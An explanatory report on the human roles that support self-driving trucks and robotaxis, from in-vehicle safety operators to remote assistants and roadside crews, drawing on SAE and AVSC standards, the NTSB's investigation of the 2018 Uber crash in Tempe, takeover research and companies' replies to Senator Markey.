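# Human supervisors of self-driving trucks and robotaxis: the work, the training and how long it will be needed

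## Who supervises a self-driving vehicle, and from where?

In self-driving trucks and robotaxis, a computer system steers, brakes and monitors traffic for all or part of a trip. Robotaxis carry passengers, so far mainly in cities; the trucks carry freight, mainly on motorways. Both still depend on people. Some ride in the vehicle, ready to take the wheel. Others sit in an operations centre, possibly in another country, and respond when a vehicle requests help. A few drive out to stranded vehicles. The jobs require different things of a person and go wrong in different ways, but public debate about self-driving vehicles often treats them as one.

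### What the machine does

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, wrote this voluntary standard with the International Organization for Standardization. Its central term is the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis.

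"Driving task" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. SAE splits driving into three layers. Operational work is split-second, such as correcting the steering slightly or braking for a sudden obstacle. Tactical work includes choosing a speed, changing lanes and deciding whether to overtake. Strategic work is planning where to go, when, and by what route. The driving task (in full, the dynamic driving task) covers the operational and tactical layers in real time, including watching the road, but not the strategic one. A dispatcher who sends a robotaxi to an address is therefore not performing the driving task.

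Every ADS on the road today works only within an operating domain, the roads, speeds, weather and hours its engineers designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a truck that may carry parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on specified roads and only in daylight. A company may set such limits because of what the technology can do, for commercial reasons, or both.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle might park on the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, but SAE also accepts a stop in the current lane. A truck stopped in a traffic lane may have done what its designers intended, but somebody still has to deal with it.

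SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and only two of them matter much here. In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls the speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road. The person at the wheel is still the driver and has to watch the road all the time. A Level 4 system performs the whole driving task within its operating domain. If something fails or the domain ends, it reaches a minimal risk condition without human help. Nobody on board has to watch the road, and SAE classes even a person in the driver's seat as a passenger while the system is driving.

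SAE bases a system's level on what the manufacturer intends the finished system to do. It says explicitly that a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4, not Level 2, even when a test driver supervises it the whole time from the driver's seat. SAE also holds that no practical set of tests could establish a system's level. A reader therefore can't tell from "Level 4" on a company's website whether anyone is sitting behind the wheel, or why, and has to look at the people's duties instead.

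### Six roles

SAE formally defines two of the roles. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a vehicle with no driver on board so that it can continue its trip when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, someone who is not at the vehicle's own controls performs some or all of the driving task in real time. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, published a best practice in November 2023 partly to stop people confusing the two. AVSC (2023) calls the conditions that prompt a request for assistance "triggers" and limits the assistant to guidance, suggestions and recommendations, without direct control.

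The other names in the table are used here for convenience. SAE calls the safety operator a "test driver", would count an observer as a passenger, and groups emergencies, dealings with the police and breakdowns under "fleet operations".

| Role | Where the person is | Must watch continuously? | Can move the vehicle? | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operator | In the vehicle, normally in the driver's seat | Yes | Yes, normally with the wheel and pedals | The ADS keeps driving, and nobody corrects a mistake it fails to detect |
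| Observer | In the vehicle, sometimes in the driver's seat | No | Not as part of the role while the ADS drives | The trip continues as normal |
| Remote assistant | Operations centre | No; answers requests | No; gives advice that the ADS can reject | The vehicle waits, finds its own way on or makes a safe stop |
| Remote driver | Elsewhere, with a control link to the vehicle | Yes, while driving | Yes, over a network | Nobody is driving, so the vehicle needs an automatic way to stop |
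| Incident responder | Operations centre | No; starts when an incident does | Usually not; some companies allow short, very slow movements | The vehicle stays put, and police and passengers lack help |
| Roadside crew | On the road, travelling to the vehicle | No | Yes, by hand after arriving | The vehicle stays where it stopped |

The jobs differ most clearly in the last column. A safety operator who looks away removes a layer of protection, because an ADS can make a mistake without detecting it, whereas a remote assistant who is slow to answer should only cause a delay. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the US senator Edward Markey that Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, designs its trucks to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no assistant responds.

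Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for assistance may be costly for the company but are not in themselves a safety problem, because the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safety. He sees the danger in a vehicle that needs help but keeps driving without requesting it.

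That account of who is responsible for what is sound, but an assistant's advice can still do harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo robotaxi that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The ADS could have rejected the advice but did not. "Not safety-critical" is therefore best read as a design requirement that the vehicle be able to stay safe without the assistant. Evidence is needed to show whether a given vehicle meets that requirement.

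EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), a set of slides from a European conference on automated driving, assigns remote assistance to the tactical layer and not the operational one. Yet tactical work is part of the driving task, which the ADS is supposed to perform in full, and an assistant who draws a path round an obstacle contributes to a tactical choice. This still counts as assistance because the ADS checks the path against its own sensors, carries out every movement and can refuse the path.

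EUCAD also treats remote monitoring, meaning a check on the state of the vehicles, as a separate function. This distinction helps reconcile two statements by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle, but it tells riders on a help page that "we monitor all of our active cars". Both can be true if somebody tracks which cars have stopped but nobody watches the road for them.

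Remote workers can advise a vehicle from any distance. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), two of Waymo's four centres are in Arizona and Michigan, and the other two are in the Philippines. Only its Event Response Team, which is based in the United States and handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped car.

### One trip, blocked by roadworks

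Suppose a robotaxi with a passenger aboard turns into a street where a road crew started work that morning. Cones close part of the road, and newly painted lines direct traffic onto the shoulder, where the ADS does not normally drive.

A safety operator watches the road throughout the trip. If the car heads for a lane closed off by cones, the operator brakes or steers at once, without waiting for a request. An observer in the same seat has no duty to intervene while the automated driving system (ADS) is driving.

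When no supervisor is on board, getting human help depends on the automated driving system (ADS) detecting that the scene is unusual. If it does, the car slows or stops and sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers a narrow question, such as which lane the cones close or whether traffic may use the shoulder. In harder cases, the assistant proposes a path. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the assistant can view live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind to see what just happened. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps reassessing the street. The car may move off before an answer arrives if the way clears, and it holds back if a cyclist rides into the proposed path.

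On the same street, a remote driver would watch through the car's cameras, steer it past the cones and brake if a worker stepped out. SAE gives a remote driver authority to overrule the ADS. During remote driving, any network delay affects each movement of the car, whereas delayed advice mostly means a longer wait at the cones.

An incident responder steps in only when something more serious happens, such as the car clipping a barrier or the police closing the street. At Waymo, the responder deals with the officers and the passenger, collects data for regulators and arranges towing. Waymo has also built a tool that lets a responder prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. The company maintains that it has no remote drivers, though a responder using this tool comes close to SAE's definition of one. After a shooting tested Waymo's arrangements, Axios' *Shooting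 chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) raised the point that remote help of any kind has limits when seconds matter.

If remote staff can't free a stuck car, a roadside crew goes to it and drives it out manually. Waymo tells riders that the crew will arrive within a few minutes and take them to their destination.

### Why job titles mislead

Almost no employer uses the names in the table. Zoox, which runs robotaxis, calls its remote assistants "tacticians". Truck developers divide and combine the remote tasks in different ways, and Transport Topics' *How Self-Driving Trucks Could Create New Jobs* lists "mission manager" among their job titles. Torc's *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) includes a "safety driver" at one company and a "senior autonomous truck operations specialist" at another. Other titles include vehicle manager and test specialist.

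Lawmakers have added their own terms. German law has a "technical supervisor", and European Union rules define a "remote intervention operator". France distinguishes an operator, who carries out remote interventions, from a supervisor, who checks that the procedures are followed, according to the French transport ministry's mobility directorate, DGITM (2024). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records that members of the United Nations group drafting international rules proposed to clarify that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were never meant to have different meanings.

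A remote worker's job title may not match their role under SAE's definitions, as two replies to Senator Markey show. Motional wrote that it does not use remote assistance operators, but its "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path while the ADS keeps driving, which is remote assistance as SAE defines it. Tesla wrote that its remote assistance operators usually send advice or short commands but may, as a last resort, take direct control at up to 10 mph. While they do so, they are remote drivers under SAE's categories, which allow one person to change roles during a single trip.

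### What "driverless" leaves open

SAE calls a vehicle's operation driverless when the vehicle is empty, or when nobody on board is driving or standing by to take over. A driverless vehicle can still get help from people elsewhere, which SAE calls remote assistance. All seven US companies that Markey questioned use remote human help, and none would disclose how often. SAE discourages the word "autonomous" because it obscures whether a vehicle relies on communication with outside parties for important functions.

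How long someone must stay in the vehicle and how long someone must stay on call are therefore separate questions that depend on different evidence. The safety operator is there for mistakes the ADS makes without detecting them, so a company that wants to remove the operator has to show that such mistakes are rare enough. Remote assistants deal with situations the ADS has detected but cannot resolve, and responders and roadside crews deal with crashes, police cordons and flat tyres. A fleet with an excellent safety record could still need all of these people on call. A company also saves much more by removing safety operators than by removing remote assistants, because an operator occupies one vehicle for a whole shift, while an assistant can help different vehicles in turn.

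Whether someone is in the driver's seat does not settle who supervises a vehicle or from where. Aurora put people back in the driver's seats of its trucks at the request of the manufacturer PACCAR, but its chief executive, Chris Urmson, maintained in Tech.co's *Driverless Truck Company Aurora Adds Humans to Driver Seats* that safe operation did not require them. A company could also empty the cab and assign each vehicle its own remote worker, who would watch live video with a finger on a stop button. The vehicle would count as driverless, but the company would have saved no labour. Britain's standards body, BSI (2023), would call that job remote driving, because its definition includes monitoring the road from out of sight in order to intervene immediately when safety requires it, even if the person never steers.

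## What does a safety operator in the vehicle do, and can a person do it reliably?

AVSC (2019) gives a safety operator one responsibility, the safe operation of the vehicle while the ADS drives, and divides it into two tasks: anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle if one happens. Experienced drivers can usually control the vehicle. But operators spend nearly the whole working day anticipating failures, and decades of research on pilots, plant operators and drivers suggest that people do this badly.

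### A shift, from vehicle checks to debriefing

Two voluntary documents set out the procedure. AVSC's best practice covers Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles being tested on public roads. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (J3018, 2020) covers prototypes from Level 3 upwards with the supervisor on board. In the 2020 revision, SAE International added content from AVSC's practice and raised J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice, so a company that follows one document also follows much of the other. Both use the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver" for the safety operator.

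Work starts before the vehicle moves. Support staff confirm that new software has passed its tests, gather the logs of earlier trips and check that the crew are rested and sober. At least once a day, the operator attends a briefing on changes to the ADS, what it still handles badly, the route and the weather forecast. A software update can change the vehicle's behaviour overnight, so the operator may have to relearn how it approaches a certain junction. The crew then walk round the vehicle to check the tyres, lights and windscreen, and to make sure that the sensors are clean, unscratched and firmly mounted. If the crew, the vehicle or the trip changes, AVSC wants the whole procedure repeated.

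Each company has its own way of engaging the system. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (HAR-19/03, 2019) gives the fullest public account of one company's method. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, wrote it after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. To engage the system in those cars, the operator pulled up a red knob on the centre console and pressed a silver button behind it. This worked only on routes Uber had already mapped. The operator could take back control at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing the knob down. AVSC asks companies to train operators to recognise whether the ADS is on, because nobody is driving if the operator wrongly thinks it is.

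While the automated driving system is in control, the operator watches the road and, less often, a display. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium bans personal devices, food, smoking and headphones, and limits conversation to the safe operation of the vehicle.

Deciding when to take over is the hard part. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety operators from eight Chinese companies. The Level 3 systems they worked with handed control back to the operator in difficult situations. The Level 4 systems did not, and instead either went to a safe state, such as pulling over, or carried on. The operator therefore had to judge continuously whether the vehicle could manage what lay ahead, and take over before it became dangerous. If the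 car is closing on a cyclist, for example, the operator has to know how late the ADS normally brakes, notice that it is later than usual, and act while there is still room to stop. Waiting another half second may show that the ADS had detected the cyclist all along, which is useful to the engineers, but it leaves less room to stop. Chu and colleagues found tensions between companies' and operators' preferences about when control should change hands.

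An operator who takes over can still crash. In one of Uber's earlier incidents, the operator took control, steered away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car.

The operator records each takeover. Uber's tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the ADS. The operator was supposed to press one if possible, then report to a supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route. AVSC recommends a debriefing where the crew go through each unplanned intervention, anything the ADS did unexpectedly, and the traffic and weather at the time. A separate team reviews situations that nobody had encountered before.

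### One operator or two, car or truck

In a two-person crew, the operator in the driver's seat watches the road while the other person takes notes, handles the equipment and stays in contact with the base. AVSC recommends at least two people on board during early testing, with a clear division of labour, though either may speak up about a hazard. An operator working alone does both jobs and has to look away from the road whenever they record an event on a tablet.

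A safety operator in a truck needs a licence for that class of vehicle and has more to check before departure than one in a car. The operator inspects the trailer as well as the tractor, including the coupling and the brake lines, and checks the load, because freight that shifts on the road changes how the truck steers and stops. The operator also has fewer ways to avoid a hazard than in a car. A sharp swerve can roll a loaded trailer, so the operator has to rely on braking and start early.

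At 65 mph a truck covers about 29 metres a second. If the operator takes 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard, decide and press the pedal, the truck travels about 73 metres before braking begins. Assuming a loaded truck slows at a steady 5 metres per second squared on a dry road, it needs another 84 metres to stop (its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration), or about 157 in all. The Volvo SUV in the Tempe crash could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, so with the same speed and delay it would need 47 metres of braking, or about 120 in all. Each further second of delay adds 29 metres to either total.

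### What long watching does to people

The vigilance decrement is the fall in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they keep watch, and it can occur even after a good night's sleep. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues) distinguishes sleep-related fatigue from fatigue caused by the task itself, and notes that vigilance can drop well before a person feels or looks sleepy. An operator who waits until they feel tired to stop may therefore stop too late.

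Overtrust can affect even an alert, well-rested operator. After hundreds of uneventful miles, looking away seems reasonable, and when the operator tries it, nothing bad happens. The NTSB calls the resulting poor monitoring "automation complacency" and cites evidence of it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

Either problem makes the operator lose track of the traffic. They must then work out where everyone is and how the vehicle is responding before deciding whether to brake or steer. This slows the takeover, and in a hurry they may choose the wrong response.

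Waymo's evidence comes from 2012 and 2013, when it was a Google project and let employees who had not worked on the system supervise it on freeways. They had two hours' training, and they knew that the system was experimental and that cameras were filming them. Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes. The effect appeared within two weeks. Some employees used their devices at length, some slept at the wheel, and all had shown clear inattention by the end. They were not professional operators, and the system was closer to a driver-assistance feature than to a modern ADS. Still, supervising long stretches of freeway with little to do is more like trucking than like a robotaxi's work in a city.

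In an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues, cited in *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), drivers who could leave speed and lane-keeping to a reliable system looked away from the road about 33% of the time. People also differ widely in how well they maintain attention (*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, 2026), so an average doesn't show which operators most need help.

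*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) is the largest recent synthesis of takeover research and covers 100 articles. It defines takeover time as the interval between the vehicle's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature that found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. For 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds. They warn that times from real cars can differ substantially from simulator times and that some drivers take much longer than average. In the truck example, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds travels 79 metres before braking begins, and slower drivers, who travel farther, are more likely to hit something.

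In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people drove 18 simulated scenarios that varied in visibility, following distance and how the vehicle ahead accelerated or braked. Their mean reaction time was 3.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. None of the three factors changed reaction time significantly.

All of these takeover times are measured from a request to take over, which a safety operator may never get. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* comes closer to the operator's situation. It tested 32 people in a simulator with a Level 2 system that reached its limits in a bend, and all of them entered the oncoming lane. Having to put their hands back on the wheel lengthened their steering reaction times to between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, which is an argument for Uber's rule about hovering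 hands. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, although half the group had received information like that in an owner's manual.

It is uncertain how far this applies to trained operators, who know that the vehicle will fail and practise for it. Chu and colleagues note that most research on people and automated vehicles comes from laboratories or short observations. In the truck study they describe, drivers used a cooperative form of adaptive cruise control over 160 miles in California, but the study examined whether they accepted the system, not how long they stayed vigilant. The Tempe crash is still the best-documented case of a trained operator failing to pay attention to the road.

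### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop through the city. The safety operator, a 44-year-old woman, was alone in the car. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the loop 73 times with the automated driving system on. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award a few months earlier. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk.

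NTSB combined the car's data with video from the cabin:

| Seconds before impact | The ADS | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the ADS classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
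| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle; still predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
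| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has steered | Turns the wheel to the left |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The ADS detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but failed to use most of that time. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no direction of travel. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

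Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared violent braking for hazards that did not exist. After the pause, the ADS would brake hard only if doing so within the system's limits could still prevent a crash. Otherwise it would slow gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The operator was supposed to handle such emergencies, but the ADS did not alert her when the pause began.

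The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Earlier in the trip, she had responded to an alert, taking control three seconds after the ADS announced that it was disengaging. The alert before the crash came only a fifth of a second before impact.

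The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding, which is enough time but not much. To stop before hitting her, the operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds after the car left a bend. Braking somewhat later would still have reduced the force of the impact.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and not doing enough to counter automation complacency. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department oversaw testing poorly.

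Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Uber's reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, so the company knew the problem was not limited to one person. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

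About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two people per car to one. Uber said a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one operator, and that the change let it run more test vehicles. Cruise, a rival developer, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB concluded that Uber had given the remaining operator more to do and removed a second person who might have seen Herzberg or deterred the operator from using the phone.

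### How well the safeguards work

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, installed cameras that monitor the operator's attention in real time, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the cameras began to address the weaknesses in oversight, but it had no later crash record to test them against. The evidence is much stronger for some of these measures than for others.

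Driver-facing cameras can catch a person looking at a phone. In Uber's new system, a chime sounded when the operator looked away for several seconds, and a supervisor received a report. AVSC recommends monitoring of this kind, or regular review of recordings where there are no live warnings. Review of recordings, the weaker option, failed in Tempe because nobody watched them. Cameras are less good at telling whether a person who faces the road has understood what is happening on it. Favaro and colleagues cite research suggesting that an operator's grasp of the need to act matters more than where the eyes point or whether the hands are on the wheel. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes an attempt to do better by combining sensor data on the driver and the vehicle into a running measure of attention. Waymo's lead on safety research,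 Francesca Favaro, says in Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that monitoring cameras help but that technology alone is not the solution.

Limits on time at the wheel are based on less evidence than their precision suggests. AVSC's baseline is a 15-minute break for every two hours of ADS operation, adjusted for the difficulty of the route, the maturity of the system and the operator's rest. For the length of the working day, AVSC found no definitive research on safety operators and pointed to rules from other jobs, including the US limit of 11 hours' driving for people who carry cargo, which applies to people who are actually driving. Among Google's employees, carelessness was common in sessions of little more than half an hour, well under AVSC's two hours. Breaks probably help with the vigilance decrement, but they don't correct overtrust. The Tempe operator had been on duty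 in the car for about 45 minutes, and NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

No controlled comparison supports using a second operator. The NTSB's argument is sensible but based on one crash. It says a second operator provides another person to watch, leaves the first with fewer tasks, and serves as a witness. A colleague can also notice drowsiness that the operator has missed. But two people who both trust the ADS may both stop watching, and adding a second operator doubles the labour in each vehicle.

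An ADS can alert the operator to take over only if it detects a problem. In real-vehicle tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that two cars requested a takeover only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. Few people could respond to so short a warning. But drivers may treat much earlier alerts as false alarms. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when the warning exceeds the time a driver needs, then worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. They favour warnings that adapt to the driver and the situation.

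The evidence for a separate automatic braking system is stronger, at least in simulation. Uber's Volvo came with one, but Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system active, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Without any response from the driver, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later solved the radar problem and left Volvo's system on.

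Waymo groups its own 20 countermeasures under five headings: continued education, awareness and reporting, real-time assessment of vigilance, extra engagement during the drive, and adaptive scheduling. Favaro and colleagues base the framework on research and more than ten years of road testing, but Waymo uses all the measures at once, so its experience can't show which of them work. The framework doesn't cover Waymo's trucks, whose operators are subject to separate federal rules on fatigue.

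### Why a better ADS makes the job harder

An early prototype makes frequent mistakes, which keep its operator alert. As the system improves and mistakes become rare, the operator has less to do, less practice at intervening and more reason to trust it. Favaro and colleagues call this by its established name, the "irony of automation", and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. Gardner Web reported that SAE, in its 2019 revision of J3018, distinguished the skills needed in early prototypes, which require frequent intervention, from those needed in more advanced vehicles. AVSC suggests that monitoring the operator may become more important as the technology matures.

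A better ADS can make the vehicle safer even if it makes the operator less attentive. The rate of crashes from ADS errors is roughly the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the operator misses. To use invented numbers, if the ADS makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the operator misses one in 20, there is a crash every 200,000 miles. If the ADS becomes ten times better but the bored operator now misses one in four, there is a crash every 400,000 miles. The tenfold improvement in the ADS has only halved the crash rate. Crashes would become more frequent only if the share of missed errors rose more than tenfold, which is impossible if the operator was already missing more than one in ten.

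Planning as though the operator still catches 19 errors out of 20 is dangerous. A company may then raise the speed, add harder streets or, as Uber did, take out the second person, relying on a safety margin that no longer exists.

Defenders of supervised testing can point to its record. Waymo (2024) told California's utilities regulator in January 2024 that its vehicles had driven tens of millions of autonomous miles on public roads. It had analysed the crash record for just over 7 million driverless miles, which suggests that a person was on board for most of the total. Uber's record also looked good before the Tempe crash. From September 2016 to March 2018 its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, usually from behind, and the test car struck something in only two.

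This is evidence that supervised testing can go on for a long time without many serious crashes. It is much weaker evidence that the operators are reliable, because the record depends on both the ADS and the operator, and a mile in which the ADS makes no dangerous error is safe even if the operator is asleep. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, some 560,000 miles, before the night the ADS failed while the operator wasn't watching the road.

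To measure the operator's contribution, a company would need to know how many dangerous errors the ADS made, how many of them the operator caught, and with how much time to spare. It could estimate these figures by replaying each takeover in simulation to see whether a crash would have followed, and by sampling cabin video from uneventful hours. Without such figures, the evidence supports relying on a trained person for short, well-monitored periods with automatic braking as a backup, but gives little reason to rely on one person alone to catch a rare failure late in a long shift.

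## What does a remote worker do when a vehicle needs help?

A remote assistant, unlike a safety operator, starts work only when a vehicle sends a request for help. Most of the public detail about this work comes from Senator Markey's inquiry. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he sent 14 questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026 and released his findings on 31 March. His office also published the companies' letters. In them, the companies explain how they intend their systems to work but give few numbers, and only Waymo mentions an outside audit of its remote assistance.

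### From question to answer

Waymo gives the fullest account of how these requests work. The automated driving system (ADS) sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous scene. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, it sometimes also sends one as a precaution when it could confidently proceed. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the cabin is clean or whether anyone is still inside. Others are for a way around an obstacle.

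The ADS stays in charge of the driving in the meantime, although Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly during these exchanges.

Software assigns each Waymo request to an available assistant who has passed the certification test for that type of question. Assistants can open only the tools they are certified to use. The assistant studies the images and replies. Waymo says the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds" but gives no more precise figure. Tesla's remote workers can see a queue of requests but cannot connect to a car until software assigns it to them.

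Waymo says that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before the assistant answers, perhaps because a delivery van has moved or the car has gathered a few more seconds of sensor data. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much the cars depend on people, which is partly why Waymo calls it immaterial. A better measure would be the share of requests in which a person's input changes what the car does. Markey also asked for that figure, but no company supplied it.

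If a reply arrives in time, the ADS compares it with what the sensors show at that moment. It can then follow the advice, delay or refuse. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and robotaxis, the system can also adjust the suggested route, and a separate control blocks expired commands so that a delayed answer should not set a vehicle moving. An exchange can take several steps. In one of Waymo's published examples, the car waits for a cyclist to pass, reverses to make room, and rejoins traffic when the assistant proposes it. The assistant then returns to a shared pool, and the next question will probably come from a different car.

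The problems that remote workers help with change as the technology does. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional credits to better lane-changing and avoidance. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these shares don't show whether its cars need less help overall.

### How much the assistant decides

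All of the companies describe this work as assistance or advice, but they leave different amounts of the decision to the assistant.

At Motional and May Mobility, the vehicle proposes a plan and a person approves it. When a Motional car meets unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up area, it stops and sends a remote assistant a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked area without waiting for it to clear. May Mobility's assistants step in when the vehicle's proposal might take it outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Their approval lifts a limit that May Mobility set in advance, but the ADS still has to validate the manoeuvre before carrying it out.

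Zoox's tacticians use a tool that shows what the robotaxi's sensors and microphones are picking up and what the ADS plans to do next. This lets them see when the ADS has misinterpreted the scene, as well as when the road is blocked. They may then assess the scene or suggest a path, and the ADS decides whether and how to use the suggestion.

Waymo relies mainly on questions and answers, as in the roadworks example. Its assistants can also ask the car to use a particular lane, a middle option between answering a question and proposing a whole path.

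Aurora's assistants send its trucks information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure. Interiano likens this to what dispatchers already do for human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow each flight from start to finish. The two views are compatible, because a trucking dispatcher who phones a driver about a closed road isn't watching the truck either.

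A Waymo robotaxi on a side street can often wait where it is for a reply, but an Aurora truck at 65 mph travels 87 metres in three seconds, so Aurora can't design its trucks to depend on a quick reply.

### After a crash

Waymo's most senior assistants make up its Event Response Team, the US-based group that handles crashes. When a car detects a possible collision, it sends an alert for a person to confirm. The alert should arrive in about 100 milliseconds, but the car pulls over without waiting for confirmation.

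A remote worker may also have to respond to a crash, as one did in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student who was on foot. The student fell, got up and walked to the kerb while the car stood in the traffic lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The student reported minor injuries.

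The assistant could not have prevented this collision, and Waymo does not expect assistants to prevent any. Afterwards, someone had to call for help, judge when the car could safely move with an injured child nearby, and speak to the police on its behalf.

Companies also differ on whether the person helping the vehicle can talk to its passengers. Tesla's remote workers can speak with riders over two-way audio, but Motional's assistants have no access to cabin cameras or microphones, so someone else has to do it.

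### Where advice becomes driving

SAE's definitions are harder to apply when a car is stuck across a lane and somebody wants to move it. One way to tell remote assistance from driving is to ask who has to notice if a pedestrian steps in front of the moving car. In remote assistance, the ADS has that responsibility. If a person elsewhere has to notice and brake, that person is driving, whatever the employer calls the job.

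Waymo's tool for moving a car off a fast road at 2 mph is close to the line between advising the car and driving it. The tool moves the car only a short distance, with the steering at fixed angles. The responder decides whether and when the car should move, and roughly in which direction, but cannot steer freely or speed up. In its letter, Waymo did not explain whether the ADS can refuse this prompt as it can refuse a suggested path. If it can, the tool resembles a very short piece of advice; otherwise, the responder is briefly driving. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

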